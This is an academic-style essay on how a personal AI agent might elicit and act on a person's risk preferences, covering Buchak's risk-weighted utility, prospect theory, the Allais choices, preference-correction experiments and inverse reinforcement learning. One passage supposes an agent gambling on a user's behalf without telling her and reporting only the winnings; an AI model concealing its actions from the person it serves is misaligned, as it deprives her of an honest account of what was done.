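Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies this to someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which has a utility of 1. It has a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so expected utility theory narrowly favours it. With R(p) = p², its value is

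1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

and the person should take the stable job. Someone who gives improvements extra weight, with R(p) = √p, values the start-up at 4.88. All three people agree about how good the outcomes are and how likely they are.

The person with R(p) = p² believes that the start-up has an 80% chance of doing better than failure and would bet accordingly, so she isn't a pessimist. Prospect theory uses the same formula for lotteries with two possible gains, but in that theory the weights may be mistakes. Someone who misreads a 50% chance as 25% gives the same answers about lotteries as someone who reads it correctly and chooses to give it a weight of 25%, so an agent can't tell from those answers which of them it is working for. It should presumably correct the misreading, but if Buchak is right, it has no similar reason to correct the choice of weight.

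### The same answers from two different people

Ann and Beth are two imaginary people. Ann follows expected utility theory, and her utility for a sum x is √x, which corresponds to r = 0.5. Beth values every pound equally and follows the risk-weighted formula with R(p) = p². An analyst asks each of them for the certainty equivalent of a gamble with a chance p of winning x and otherwise getting nothing.

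For Ann, the lottery has an expected utility of p√x. The sure sum with that utility is (p√x)², or xp².

For Beth, the lottery is worth 0 + p² × (x − 0), which is also xp².

They give the same answer for every prize and every probability. Both say that a 50% chance of £400 is worth £100, and that a 10% chance of £1,000 is worth £10. We could not tell them apart by asking more questions of this kind, however carefully they answered.

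Now take a lottery that pays £400 or £100 with equal chances.

| | How the lottery is valued | Certainty equivalent | Choice when offered a sure £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (½ × 20 + ½ × 10)² | £225 | the lottery |
| Beth | £100 + ¼ × £300 | £175 | the sure £200 |

An agent that used √x for both of them would gamble on Beth's behalf when she wanted the £200, even though all her answers were accurate.

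The certainty-equivalent method does include one lottery with two non-zero prizes, but an analyst could still miss the problem. On a scale from £0 to £400, Beth's three answers would be £100, £25 and £175, with utilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. The analyst can draw a smooth, ordinary-looking curve through those points, and would discover the problem only by asking a further question. According to the curve, an even chance of £25 or £175 should be as good as a sure £100, but Beth would value it at £62.50.

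With enough questions of the right kind, the analyst can separate a person's utility function from their risk function. Buchak proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a set of axioms weaker than those of expected utility theory, they fit only one risk function and only one utility function, apart from the utility function's zero point and unit. The trade-off method would also distinguish Ann from Beth, because the probabilities cancel out, leaving a curve for Ann and a straight line for Beth.

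### Using the curve where there is no risk

Mistaking Beth for Ann can do harm even in choices that involve no gamble. Suppose Beth's agent decides which evening jobs to accept for her. Each evening of work is as bad for her as £100 is good, so she would work three evenings for anything over £300. Someone offers her £400 for three evenings. On the √x scale £100 has a utility of 10, so the agent counts the three evenings as a loss of 30 and the £400 as a gain of only 20. It turns the job down because it has treated her caution about gambles as a sign that she has little use for more money.

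The same confusion can distort a comparison between people. Suppose an agent has £100 to give to either Beth or Carl. Carl, like Beth, values every pound equally, but he is risk neutral. The designer scales both elicited functions from 0 for nothing to 1 for £400. On that scale £100 is worth 0.5 to Beth and 0.25 to Carl, so the agent gives it to Beth as if she needed it more, although the two differ only in how they feel about gambles.

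*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) describes a consensus that formed among economists after 1950. They needed numerical utilities for several purposes, including risky choices, choices over time, judgments of social welfare and measures of quality of life. They agreed that each kind of utility should be used only in its own area, and that nobody should assume the kinds were the same. It is tempting to ignore this when building a general-purpose agent, because using a single function for everything is convenient.

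### Comparing value with and without risk

Whether real people are like Ann or like Beth is an empirical question. To study it, researchers need to measure value without using gambles. They usually ask about strength of preference, such as whether going from £0 to £10 is a bigger improvement than going from £100 to £110, and compare the resulting value curve with a utility curve elicited from lotteries. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative risk aversion*, argued that the usual measures of risk attitude mix up strength of preference with attitude to risk, and worked out a way to separate the two.

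In *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, Smidts (1997) measured the utility and value curves of 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices, in two consecutive years. If risk attitude came only from diminishing value, the two curves would have the same shape. Smidts clearly rejected that hypothesis. Most of the farmers were risk seeking relative to their value curves, meaning they were less cautious about money than those curves would suggest. A designer therefore can't recover people's values by straightening everyone's utility curve a little, because for most of these farmers that would have been a correction in the wrong direction.

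Correcting each person's curve separately would also be difficult. The farmers' attitudes to risk about value did not change significantly overall between the two years, but individual farmers' measurements in one year correlated weakly with those in the other.

Klimack and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes*, found a difference between value and utility in a non-monetary decision with several dimensions. They tried five families of functions for converting value into utility, and an S-shaped one fitted best. With such a function, a person is risk seeking about value over one part of the scale and risk averse over another. People's choices did not show constant relative risk aversion. Unlike in earlier work on economic decisions, probability equivalents and certainty equivalents gave similar results, so the difference between value and utility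 was probably not an artifact of one elicitation method.

Abdellaoui and his co-authors give a different explanation of such gaps. The classic comparisons assumed expected utility theory, so if people weighted probabilities unevenly, the weighting had to show up in the utility curve. Their own experiment measured utility for money in four ways:

- **Strength of preference.** People made judgments that involved neither choice nor risk.
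- **The trade-off method.** These utilities did not differ significantly from the strength-of-preference results.
- **Certainty equivalents for lotteries with a ⅓ chance of the better prize.** People's weights are usually close to the true probabilities at that point, and again there was no significant difference.
- **Certainty equivalents for lotteries with a ⅔ chance.** Distortion is usually greatest there, and the utilities calculated under expected utility theory differed significantly from the other three sets. Once Abdellaoui and colleagues allowed for probability weighting, all four agreed.

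Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two things are equal, but the last measurement shows that the experiment could detect differences of a realistic size. The result suggests that real people are partly like Beth, with the weights accounting for some of their caution and the curve for the rest. It is less clear whether this result extends beyond money. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a similar finding for migraine, but Klimack and colleagues' decision was more complicated than either the money or the migraine decisions.

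The disagreement matters less to an agent's designer than it may seem, because on either view a curve fitted to ordinary gambles under expected utility theory isn't a reliable measure of value. If Abdellaoui and colleagues are right, the designer can fix this by measuring value and attitude to risk separately. Strength-of-preference questions or the trade-off method would show that Beth values every pound equally. Her certainty equivalent of £100 for a 50% chance of £400 would then show that R(0.5) is 0.25. The agent could use both measurements for gambles and only the value scale for evening jobs.

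### Putting the risk into the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that Beth needs no risk function, because the analyst has described her outcomes in too little detail. Thoma's chapter illustrates this with Machina's paradox. Two lotteries each have a hundred tickets, 99 of which win a trip to Venice. The last ticket gives its holder a film about Venice in one lottery and a boring evening at home in the other. Someone who normally prefers films to boredom might prefer the boring evening here, because the film would remind her of what she had missed. Her preference seems to violate the independence axiom, but it violates no axiom if we list watching the film with that disappointment as a separate outcome from just watching the film.

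Clatterbuck and colleagues consider the same reply for their diners: perhaps Kate simply values reliability more than Nate does.

For lotteries with two prizes, the reply fits Beth perfectly. Suppose that whenever she gets the smaller prize she feels disappointed, and that the disappointment is as bad as losing p times the amount she missed, where p was her chance of the larger prize. In the lottery for £400 or £100 she can miss £300, and half of that is £150. The smaller prize is then worth £100 − £150, or −£50, and the average of £400 and −£50 is £175, exactly what Beth says. In general, if the smaller prize is a and the larger one is a + g, the expected utility is

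p(a + g) + (1 − p)(a − pg) = a + p²g

which is the risk-weighted formula with R(p) = p². So Beth could equally well be someone who follows expected utility theory and is more disappointed the likelier she was to win. Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, shows that the rewriting works generally. Ordinary probabilities can do the weighting in Buchak's formula if the adjustment for risk is moved to the utilities.

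An agent may have to act differently depending on which description is true. If Beth only minds the feeling of disappointment, an agent could gamble without telling her and report just the sum she had won. She would never know what she had missed, so the agent should prefer the lottery, which pays £250 on average, to the sure £200. But some people care about having a guarantee, not just about feeling secure. If Beth is one of them, hiding the gamble from her doesn't make it any better for her.

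The reply also has limits. Thoma cites Michael Weber's extensive argument that disappointment and regret can't account for the Allais choices, a common pattern that breaks the independence axiom. The more general objection is that redescription can make any choice fit the theory. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so her preferences form a circle. If we treat "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different outcomes, the circle disappears. In a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, Buchak points out that without some limit on redescription, nobody could violate the theory. We also couldn't infer anything from what a person preferred in one situation about what she would prefer in a slightly different one.

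Elicitation would be impossible if £100 counted as a new outcome whenever Beth might have won something else. The certainty-equivalent method reuses her answer of £100 as a prize in later lotteries, and this works only if the £100 is still the same outcome. Otherwise, every new lottery would contain outcomes that no earlier question had measured.

Most philosophers therefore accept some restriction, and Buchak's chapter sets out three. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would do so only if the person actually prefers one, and Philip Pettit only if they differ in some property that she wants or wants to avoid. An agent's designer who applies Broome's rule has to decide which of the person's concerns are reasonable. The other two rules leave that judgment to the person, but applying them requires knowledge of her mind that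 her choices may not provide.

Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, which bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences make sense if staying at home when he could have climbed a mountain is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. No experimenter could offer him a choice between those two outcomes, because each depends on which alternative he turned down. To find out whether he distinguishes them, an agent would have to ask him for his reasons.

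The disappointment rule that fits Beth does make testable predictions about new lotteries, because it fixes in advance how much disappointment comes with each prize. But it fits her choices only by adding a rule about risk to her straight-line value for money. Whether the designer calls that rule disappointment or a risk function, the agent needs it as well as the value scale, and a single curve over sums of money can't supply both.

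## Which elicited preferences are mistakes

We can't tell from a person's answers about lotteries whether she has misjudged the odds or deliberately gives them less weight. The case for elicited utility assumes that she would endorse her measured attitude on reflection. Researchers have tested this by finding people whose choices break the axioms of expected utility theory and giving them a chance to change those choices.

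### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known of these choices in 1953. Clatterbuck and colleagues give a version in which people choose between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D. Each bet is like a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
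| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, preferring A to B means that

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m)

But preferring D to C means that

0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

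No utility function can satisfy both inequalities. An analyst can still fit a curve to these answers, but an agent that follows the curve will contradict at least one of the answers.

The choices break the independence axiom. A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and C and D differ on the same tickets in the same way. Within each pair, the other 89 tickets pay the same whichever bet she picks, so according to the axiom they shouldn't affect her choice.

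Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, first chose as most people do. He then changed his mind about the second pair and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error. Not everyone agrees that his original choices were a mistake. Under risk-weighted expected utility, for example, it can be reasonable to make both of the common choices.

Even if the combination is a mistake, it isn't clear which of the two preferences is wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that a consistent person could prefer either A and C or B and D, and expected utility theory doesn't favour either pair. An artificial agent that knew only that someone had made a mistake would not know whether to get her the sure million.

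### How prospect theory describes people's choices

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It departs from expected utility theory in three main ways.

First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation. In an example from *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Anthony has $1 million and Betty has $4 million. Each can choose between ending up with $2 million for certain and an equal chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility function for wealth, expected utility theory predicts the same choice for both. According to prospect theory, Anthony sees the $2 million as a gain and will probably take it, while Betty sees it as a loss and will probably gamble to avoid it.

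Second, losses count for more than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a change x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

By this formula, losing £100 is as bad as winning about £250 is good.

Third, people weight probabilities unevenly. For gains, the 1992 estimate was

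w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1−p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its weight. (In the 1992 version, the weights for lotteries with several gains depend on the chance of doing at least that well, as in Buchak's formula.)

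These weights can explain the Allais choices. Reducing the chance of winning from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by 0.09, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers its weight by less than 0.01. The extra 1% chance of getting nothing therefore matters much more in the first decision than in the second. With these weights, people will choose A and D if they value $5 million between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million.

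The weights also produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. By the formulas above, a 10% chance of $25 is worth about $3.70, more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance of $25 is worth about $17, less than its average payoff of $22.50. So people seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid risk when a gain is likely. They do the reverse for losses.

### Copying or correcting

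*Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that an agent that deals with people should take account of how they reason. If it is selling a house, it could use prospect theory to predict that a buyer will mind a surcharge more than he would welcome an equal discount. But predicting people well doesn't by itself make prospect theory the right guide for the agent's own decisions, and the agent doesn't have to let the wording of an offer affect them in the same way.

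A designer has three main options. The agent can copy the person's behaviour with its distortions, remove the distortions and use what is left, or show the person her inconsistencies and use what she then chooses.

An agent that copied the typical pattern would pay up to $3.70 for a 10% chance of $25, and would lose about $120 on average if it paid that price a hundred times. It would also make different decisions for Anthony and Betty when the final sums were the same. Kahneman and Tversky did not recommend such behaviour. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes their 1979 statement that departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

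Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose a way to remove the distortions. Traditional decision analysis uses expected utility theory both to infer a person's utilities from her answers and to recommend a decision. Bleichrodt and colleagues keep it for the recommendation, because they assume it is the right standard for decisions, but use prospect theory to interpret the answers.

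The person who finds a sure £93 as good as a 50% chance of £300 illustrates this kind of correction. Taken at face value, her answer gives £93 a utility of 0.5, on a scale where £0 has utility 0 and £300 has utility 1. But if she gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.42, the lottery was worth only 0.42 to her when she compared it with the £93, so the corrected utility of £93 is 0.42.

Now suppose an analyst asks what chance of £300 would be as good as a sure £93, and she says 70%. Her two answers conflict, since taken at face value this one gives £93 a utility of 0.7. Prospect theory can explain the conflict if she now treats the £93 as her reference point. Compared with £93, the lottery offers a chance p of a gain and a chance 1 − p of a loss. If the utility of £93 is u, the gain is worth 1 − u and the loss costs u, so she finds the options equally good when

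w(p) × (1 − u) = 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Here w⁻ is the weighting function for losses, which uses the parameter 0.69 instead of 0.61. A 70% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.53, and a 30% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.33. Solving for u gives 0.42 again, so the corrected answers agree.

In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, the corrections also removed the discrepancies between the two methods in people's real answers. This suggests that prospect theory correctly describes how people arrive at their answers, but it doesn't show that the part of those answers that the corrections removed was a mistake. If the person with the £93 is following Buchak's theory and has chosen a weight of 0.42, the correction removes part of the attitude to risk that the agent is supposed to follow.

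Correcting her utility function can have awkward consequences. Her coefficient of relative risk aversion falls from 0.41 to about 0.26, and the gamble is worth about £117 under the corrected function. Her agent would now turn down a sure £100 to take a gamble that she has just said is worth £93 to her.

The weights in this example also describe a typical person and may be wrong for her. Richard's results in Moldova suggested that people differ more in how they treat probabilities than in their utility for money, but this correction assumes that everyone treats them alike. The typical weights don't always fit groups either. In a later study of health decisions, Bleichrodt and Pinto found less overweighting of small probabilities than researchers usually report. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that the 1992 version of the theory explained their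 experimental data poorly.

Bleichrodt and colleagues propose the correction for cases where an analyst can't interactively help the person correct her own biases. A medical analyst choosing a policy for a whole class of patients may be unable to do this, but a personal agent usually can, because it can ask her questions.

### Showing people their inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested what people do when they see that their choices conflict with a rule they accept. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first decided which rules could be used to make choices for them. A transitivity rule, for example, would select A over C for a participant who chose A over B and B over C. Coloured circles represented the lotteries, so participants judged each rule without knowing which prizes it would apply to. If they rejected a rule, they made the relevant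 choice themselves.

About 85% of people accepted each of six axioms, one of which was independence, accepted by 83%. To check that people weren't agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would choose C over A in the example above, and only about 10% accepted those. This is unusually direct evidence that people will delegate a decision to a consistent procedure, although a simple rule with no other aims is easier to trust than most agents.

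The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had selected to provoke violations of the axioms. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, each person saw the axiom next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. All the decisions could affect their payment. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it in 37%.

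Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the person's own standards. The 37% are harder for an agent, because the person has accepted a rule and insisted on breaking it. It would be hard to argue that she endorses the rule in that case, or that she has rejected it.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used choices closer to those an investment agent would make. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They described the same investments in several ways. For example, one version might show a gamble in two stages, and another might reduce it to a single list of outcomes and probabilities. When a student chose differently in the two versions, she saw both choices together and said whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change either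 choice, both or neither.

Among those who attended both sessions, inconsistencies between versions fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When asked to reconsider pairs of choices, people changed 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of those that were already consistent.

Benjamin and colleagues split the independence axiom into six simpler principles and saw no improvement for one of them, the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. This principle concerns people who compare what they get with what they might have got. The result could matter for the Allais choices, where someone who picks B and gets nothing has missed a guaranteed million. It also fits the view that caring about a missed chance is a reason for a choice and not always a mistake.

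When Benjamin and colleagues fitted constant relative risk aversion to people's choices, they found that the procedure cut the variance of the random errors by 70%. They found no systematic change in average risk aversion, though their estimates of the average were imprecise. The result is still encouraging for defenders of elicited utility, because it suggests that people's caution isn't just a by-product of inconsistency.

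Neither experiment tested the level of people's risk aversion, though. Someone can be extremely cautious without ever contradicting herself, and this procedure would then have no contradiction to show her. Because she is consistent, the agent can represent her choices with a utility function, but it can't conclude that she would endorse being so cautious if she considered what she was giving up.

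The results may also reflect pressure to be consistent. A student who wants to please the researchers would fix inconsistent pairs and leave consistent ones alone, so the 1.9% figure doesn't rule this out. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed axioms are a better check, because people were much more willing to drop those than the real ones. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that existing tests for mistakes all involve some "education" or "preaching". In a 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and many continued to violate it. An agent should explain inconsistencies carefully, since it could talk someone out of a preference she would otherwise have kept.

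### The same patterns without any risk

A person may also be bad at working out what a lottery is worth. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with sure payments that looked like them. In one task, participants saw 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50.

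No attitude to risk can justify valuing the mirror at anything but $22.50. Yet the 184 people in the main experiment showed the fourfold pattern in mirrors too. By Oprea's measure, the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People whose valuations were further from the average payment in one version tended to be further from it in the other (correlation 0.68).

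Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting comes from the difficulty of valuing a complicated object. People use shortcuts that give roughly the right answer, and these produce the same errors with or without risk. If so, an agent that copied people's probability weights would copy their calculation errors. Switching the elicitation method from price lists to the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also changed people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

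Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that the experiment had confused people. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got every question right, the median person valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries in line with prospect theory. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants valued a worse option above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

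Simonsohn also shows how careless answers could make people seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. A 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50 on average, and most of the answers on a scale from $0 to $25 are higher than that, so someone who picks at random will usually overvalue it. She will usually undervalue a 90% chance, which pays $22.50 on average, because most of the answers are lower.

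In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. He also shows that people who made no errors on these questions still overvalued and undervalued mirrors in the familiar way on average, though the median person among them did not. Their errors in valuing mirrors still predicted how they valued lotteries. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, replies that a few large errors can distort an average, and that only about 3% of people gave a value close to the average for the mirror of the 10% lottery.

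The two sides agree more than they seem to, because random answers and shortcuts are both errors in valuation, and Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says the mirrors were meant to measure such errors. Wakker argues that the results support prospect theory, because Kahneman and Tversky had always regarded the pattern as irrational and had traced it to general features of perception. The two sides disagree about how much of the pattern remains in people who understand the task. Much of it remained for the median participant who made no comprehension errors, so an agent can't assume that every uneven weight comes from bad arithmetic.

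An agent could use mirrors to find out which kind of person it is working for. Suppose someone values a 90% chance of $25 at $17. If she also values a sure payment of 90% of $25 at $17, her answer about the lottery is poor evidence of how she feels about risk. If she values the sure payment at $22.50, she can do the arithmetic, and the agent has more reason to respect her $17 valuation of the lottery. The agent would first have to check that she hadn't mistaken the mirror for a lottery, because if she had, it might dismiss a real preference as an error.

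### The inner rational agent

Both correction and reconsideration assume that people have true preferences to recover. Infante and colleagues object that economists who correct people's preferences imagine a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, whose wishes get distorted before they show up in the person's choices. They call this chooser the inner rational agent, though "agent" here doesn't mean software. Economists can describe the distortions in detail, but they only assume that the inner chooser exists and is rational.

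One example is an experiment in which students valued coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who had just received a mug and could sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. The second group's reference point explains the difference, and it seems a bad reason for wanting more than twice as much money. But this doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high, and the students may have no true valuation for a correction to recover.

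The objection applies to the corrected utility of 0.42. An agent that uses this number assumes that, if the person had weighted the odds correctly, she would have valued £93 at 0.42 of the way from nothing to £300. But she might have thought about the whole problem differently.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that corrected preferences needn't already exist in the person's mind. In a passage that Benjamin and colleagues quote, he describes them as an account of what matters most to the person, which she "can affirm or dispute". *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a related defense of correction, distinguishing rationality in how a person reasons from rationality in how her attitudes fit together. A correction that aims only to make her attitudes fit together doesn't need to assume a flawless reasoner inside her.

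These replies make correction more defensible, but they don't settle which consistent set of attitudes to choose. Someone who makes the Allais choices could become consistent by switching to B or by switching to C. In a reconsideration experiment she chooses between these herself, so nobody has to guess what an ideal version of her would prefer. Her choice could still depend on how the researcher presents the conflict, just as the students' valuations depended on whether they already had the mug.

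Glenn Harrison and Don Ross question whether expected utility theory should be the target. In a passage that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, they say that judgments about people's welfare should recognize that "people are not expected utility maximizers". If they are right, an agent that corrects someone's preferences until they fit the theory may be acting on preferences she doesn't have. In *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (2017), they also discuss "boosting", the proposal to improve people's general reasoning skills and the ways they can represent a problem. An agent could do something similar by showing someone a picture of the hundred tickets before asking about the bets.

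### What an agent may correct

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. An agent that switches them to a cheaper tariff isn't imposing its own values, because the customers already want to pay less for the same thing. The agent can be just as confident that a sure payment of 90% of $25 is worth $22.50, whatever the person says. It can also refuse to pay more for a 10% chance of a prize than for a 90% chance of the same prize.

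When two descriptions of the same gamble lead a person to different choices, the agent knows that something is wrong but not which choice to keep. It should show her both and ask. Participants in Benjamin and colleagues' study revised fewer than half of their inconsistent choices when asked, so the agent may have to ask again, and some conflicts may remain. If she can't be reached, the correction for typical weights may be better than using her answers uncorrected, particularly for gambles unlike any she was asked about.

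If she sees the tickets laid out and still prefers A to B and D to C, the agent has no mistake left to correct, unless it imposes the independence axiom on her. To follow her choices, it will need more than a utility function, such as a separate set of weights for risk.

The same applies to the person who valued the gamble at £93. If the agent suspects that she has misjudged the odds, it can tell her that the gamble pays £150 on average and nothing half the time, and ask again. If she still says £93, the agent should take the sure £100.

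## Learning a risk attitude from observed behaviour

An agent may be able to work out how much risk a person accepts without asking her, by going through her past trades or watching how she drives. These choices have real consequences for her, unlike most answers to a questionnaire. But the agent still has to fit a function to what it observes, and that function has to represent her attitude to risk correctly. The agent also has to guess what she thought the odds were, whereas a questionnaire gives her the odds.

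### From behaviour back to goals

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a score, called a reward, for each step it takes and learns to earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes a person's behaviour and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour optimal, or close to it. If a driver slows down near schools, for example, the program might infer that she gains a little by arriving early and loses a great deal by hitting a child.

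To do this, the program needs to know which actions she could have taken, how likely each was to lead to each result, and how much less she cares about rewards that come later (her discount rate). It also needs a model of choice, a rule connecting what she wants to what she does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the three most common models. In the simplest, she always takes the best action. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, she takes better actions more often but sometimes worse ones. In the third, she maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping her behaviour random.

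How accurate the rewards have to be depends on their use. If the aim is to copy an expert's driving, inaccurate rewards do no harm as long as they help the agent copy it. But an agent that decides for someone in new situations needs rewards that match what that person wants.

Apart from the noise, the standard models assume that she cares only about her average total reward and is therefore risk neutral about the total. If she is cautious, the program can account for her caution only by changing the rewards. It then makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that turned down evening work for Beth because she disliked gambles.

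*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) avoids this by using a reward function to describe the task and a separate utility function U to describe the person's attitude to risk. She chooses the behaviour that gives the highest average value of U(total reward). If U is a straight line, this is the standard model.

A program could be given the rewards and infer U, be given U and infer the rewards, or infer both. Lazzati and Metelli study the first case, which is realistic when the rewards are sums of money. Inferring both requires the fewest assumptions but is the hardest.

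### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose an agent sees someone take a sure £100 when she could have had a 50% chance of £300. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | What it assumes about her | What the agent should do with the same offer |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | She knows the odds, and her r is above 0.37 | take the £100 |
| Pessimistic belief | She values every pound equally, but thinks the chance of £300 is below a third | gamble |
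| Slip | She values every pound equally and knows the odds, but picked the wrong option | gamble |

To compare the slip with the other two, the agent needs to know how often she makes slips. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference in value between two options into the probability of choosing one of them:

P(she chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [V(A) − V(B)]))

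V(A) and V(B) are the values of the options to her, and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β rises, she makes fewer mistakes. A program that uses the model looks for the values that make her observed choices most probable.

If she values every pound equally, the gamble is worth £150 to her, which is £50 more than the sure option. With β at 0.02 per pound, she takes the gamble 73% of the time and refuses it 27%. If the gamble were worth £150 more than the sure option, she would refuse it only 5% of the time. The model predicts that mistakes are most common when the options are close in value.

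One refusal is then weak evidence of caution. Five in a row would be much stronger evidence, because a risk-neutral person with this β would do that only about once in 700 cases. But repeated refusals don't help the agent distinguish caution from a pessimistic belief, since a pessimist would also refuse every time. If the agent let her toss the coin a few hundred times, she could correct a mistaken belief about that coin. The agent still wouldn't know whether she gives a 50% chance less than its full weight when she decides, as Beth does.

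### Goals and irrationality

Collecting more behaviour does not solve the general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a "planner", which contains all her biases and mistakes and turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

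Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function fits every possible behaviour. Their one-line proof pairs any reward function with a planner that produces a person's actual behaviour whatever the rewards are. Watching her for longer would not help, because they assume that the observer can already predict everything she will do.

Scientists usually deal with such absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless:

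- She wants nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to do anything except what she is doing, and she always fails.

Even if we exclude these, any sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple. We get it by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before it acts. For example, someone who takes the £100 might want money and dislike risk, or she might want to lose money but systematically choose badly for that goal.

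The proof that any reward function fits is beyond dispute, but the results about simplicity are less secure. They depend on the programming language, since a language could have a very short command for any explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal reasons for believing that an accurate account of a person would be longer than the useless ones. For example, an accurate account would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what she will pay, and why they seem to influence her more for chocolate than for wine.

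Opposite goals can fit the same behaviour even when nobody is irrational. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been playing as if he had it. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

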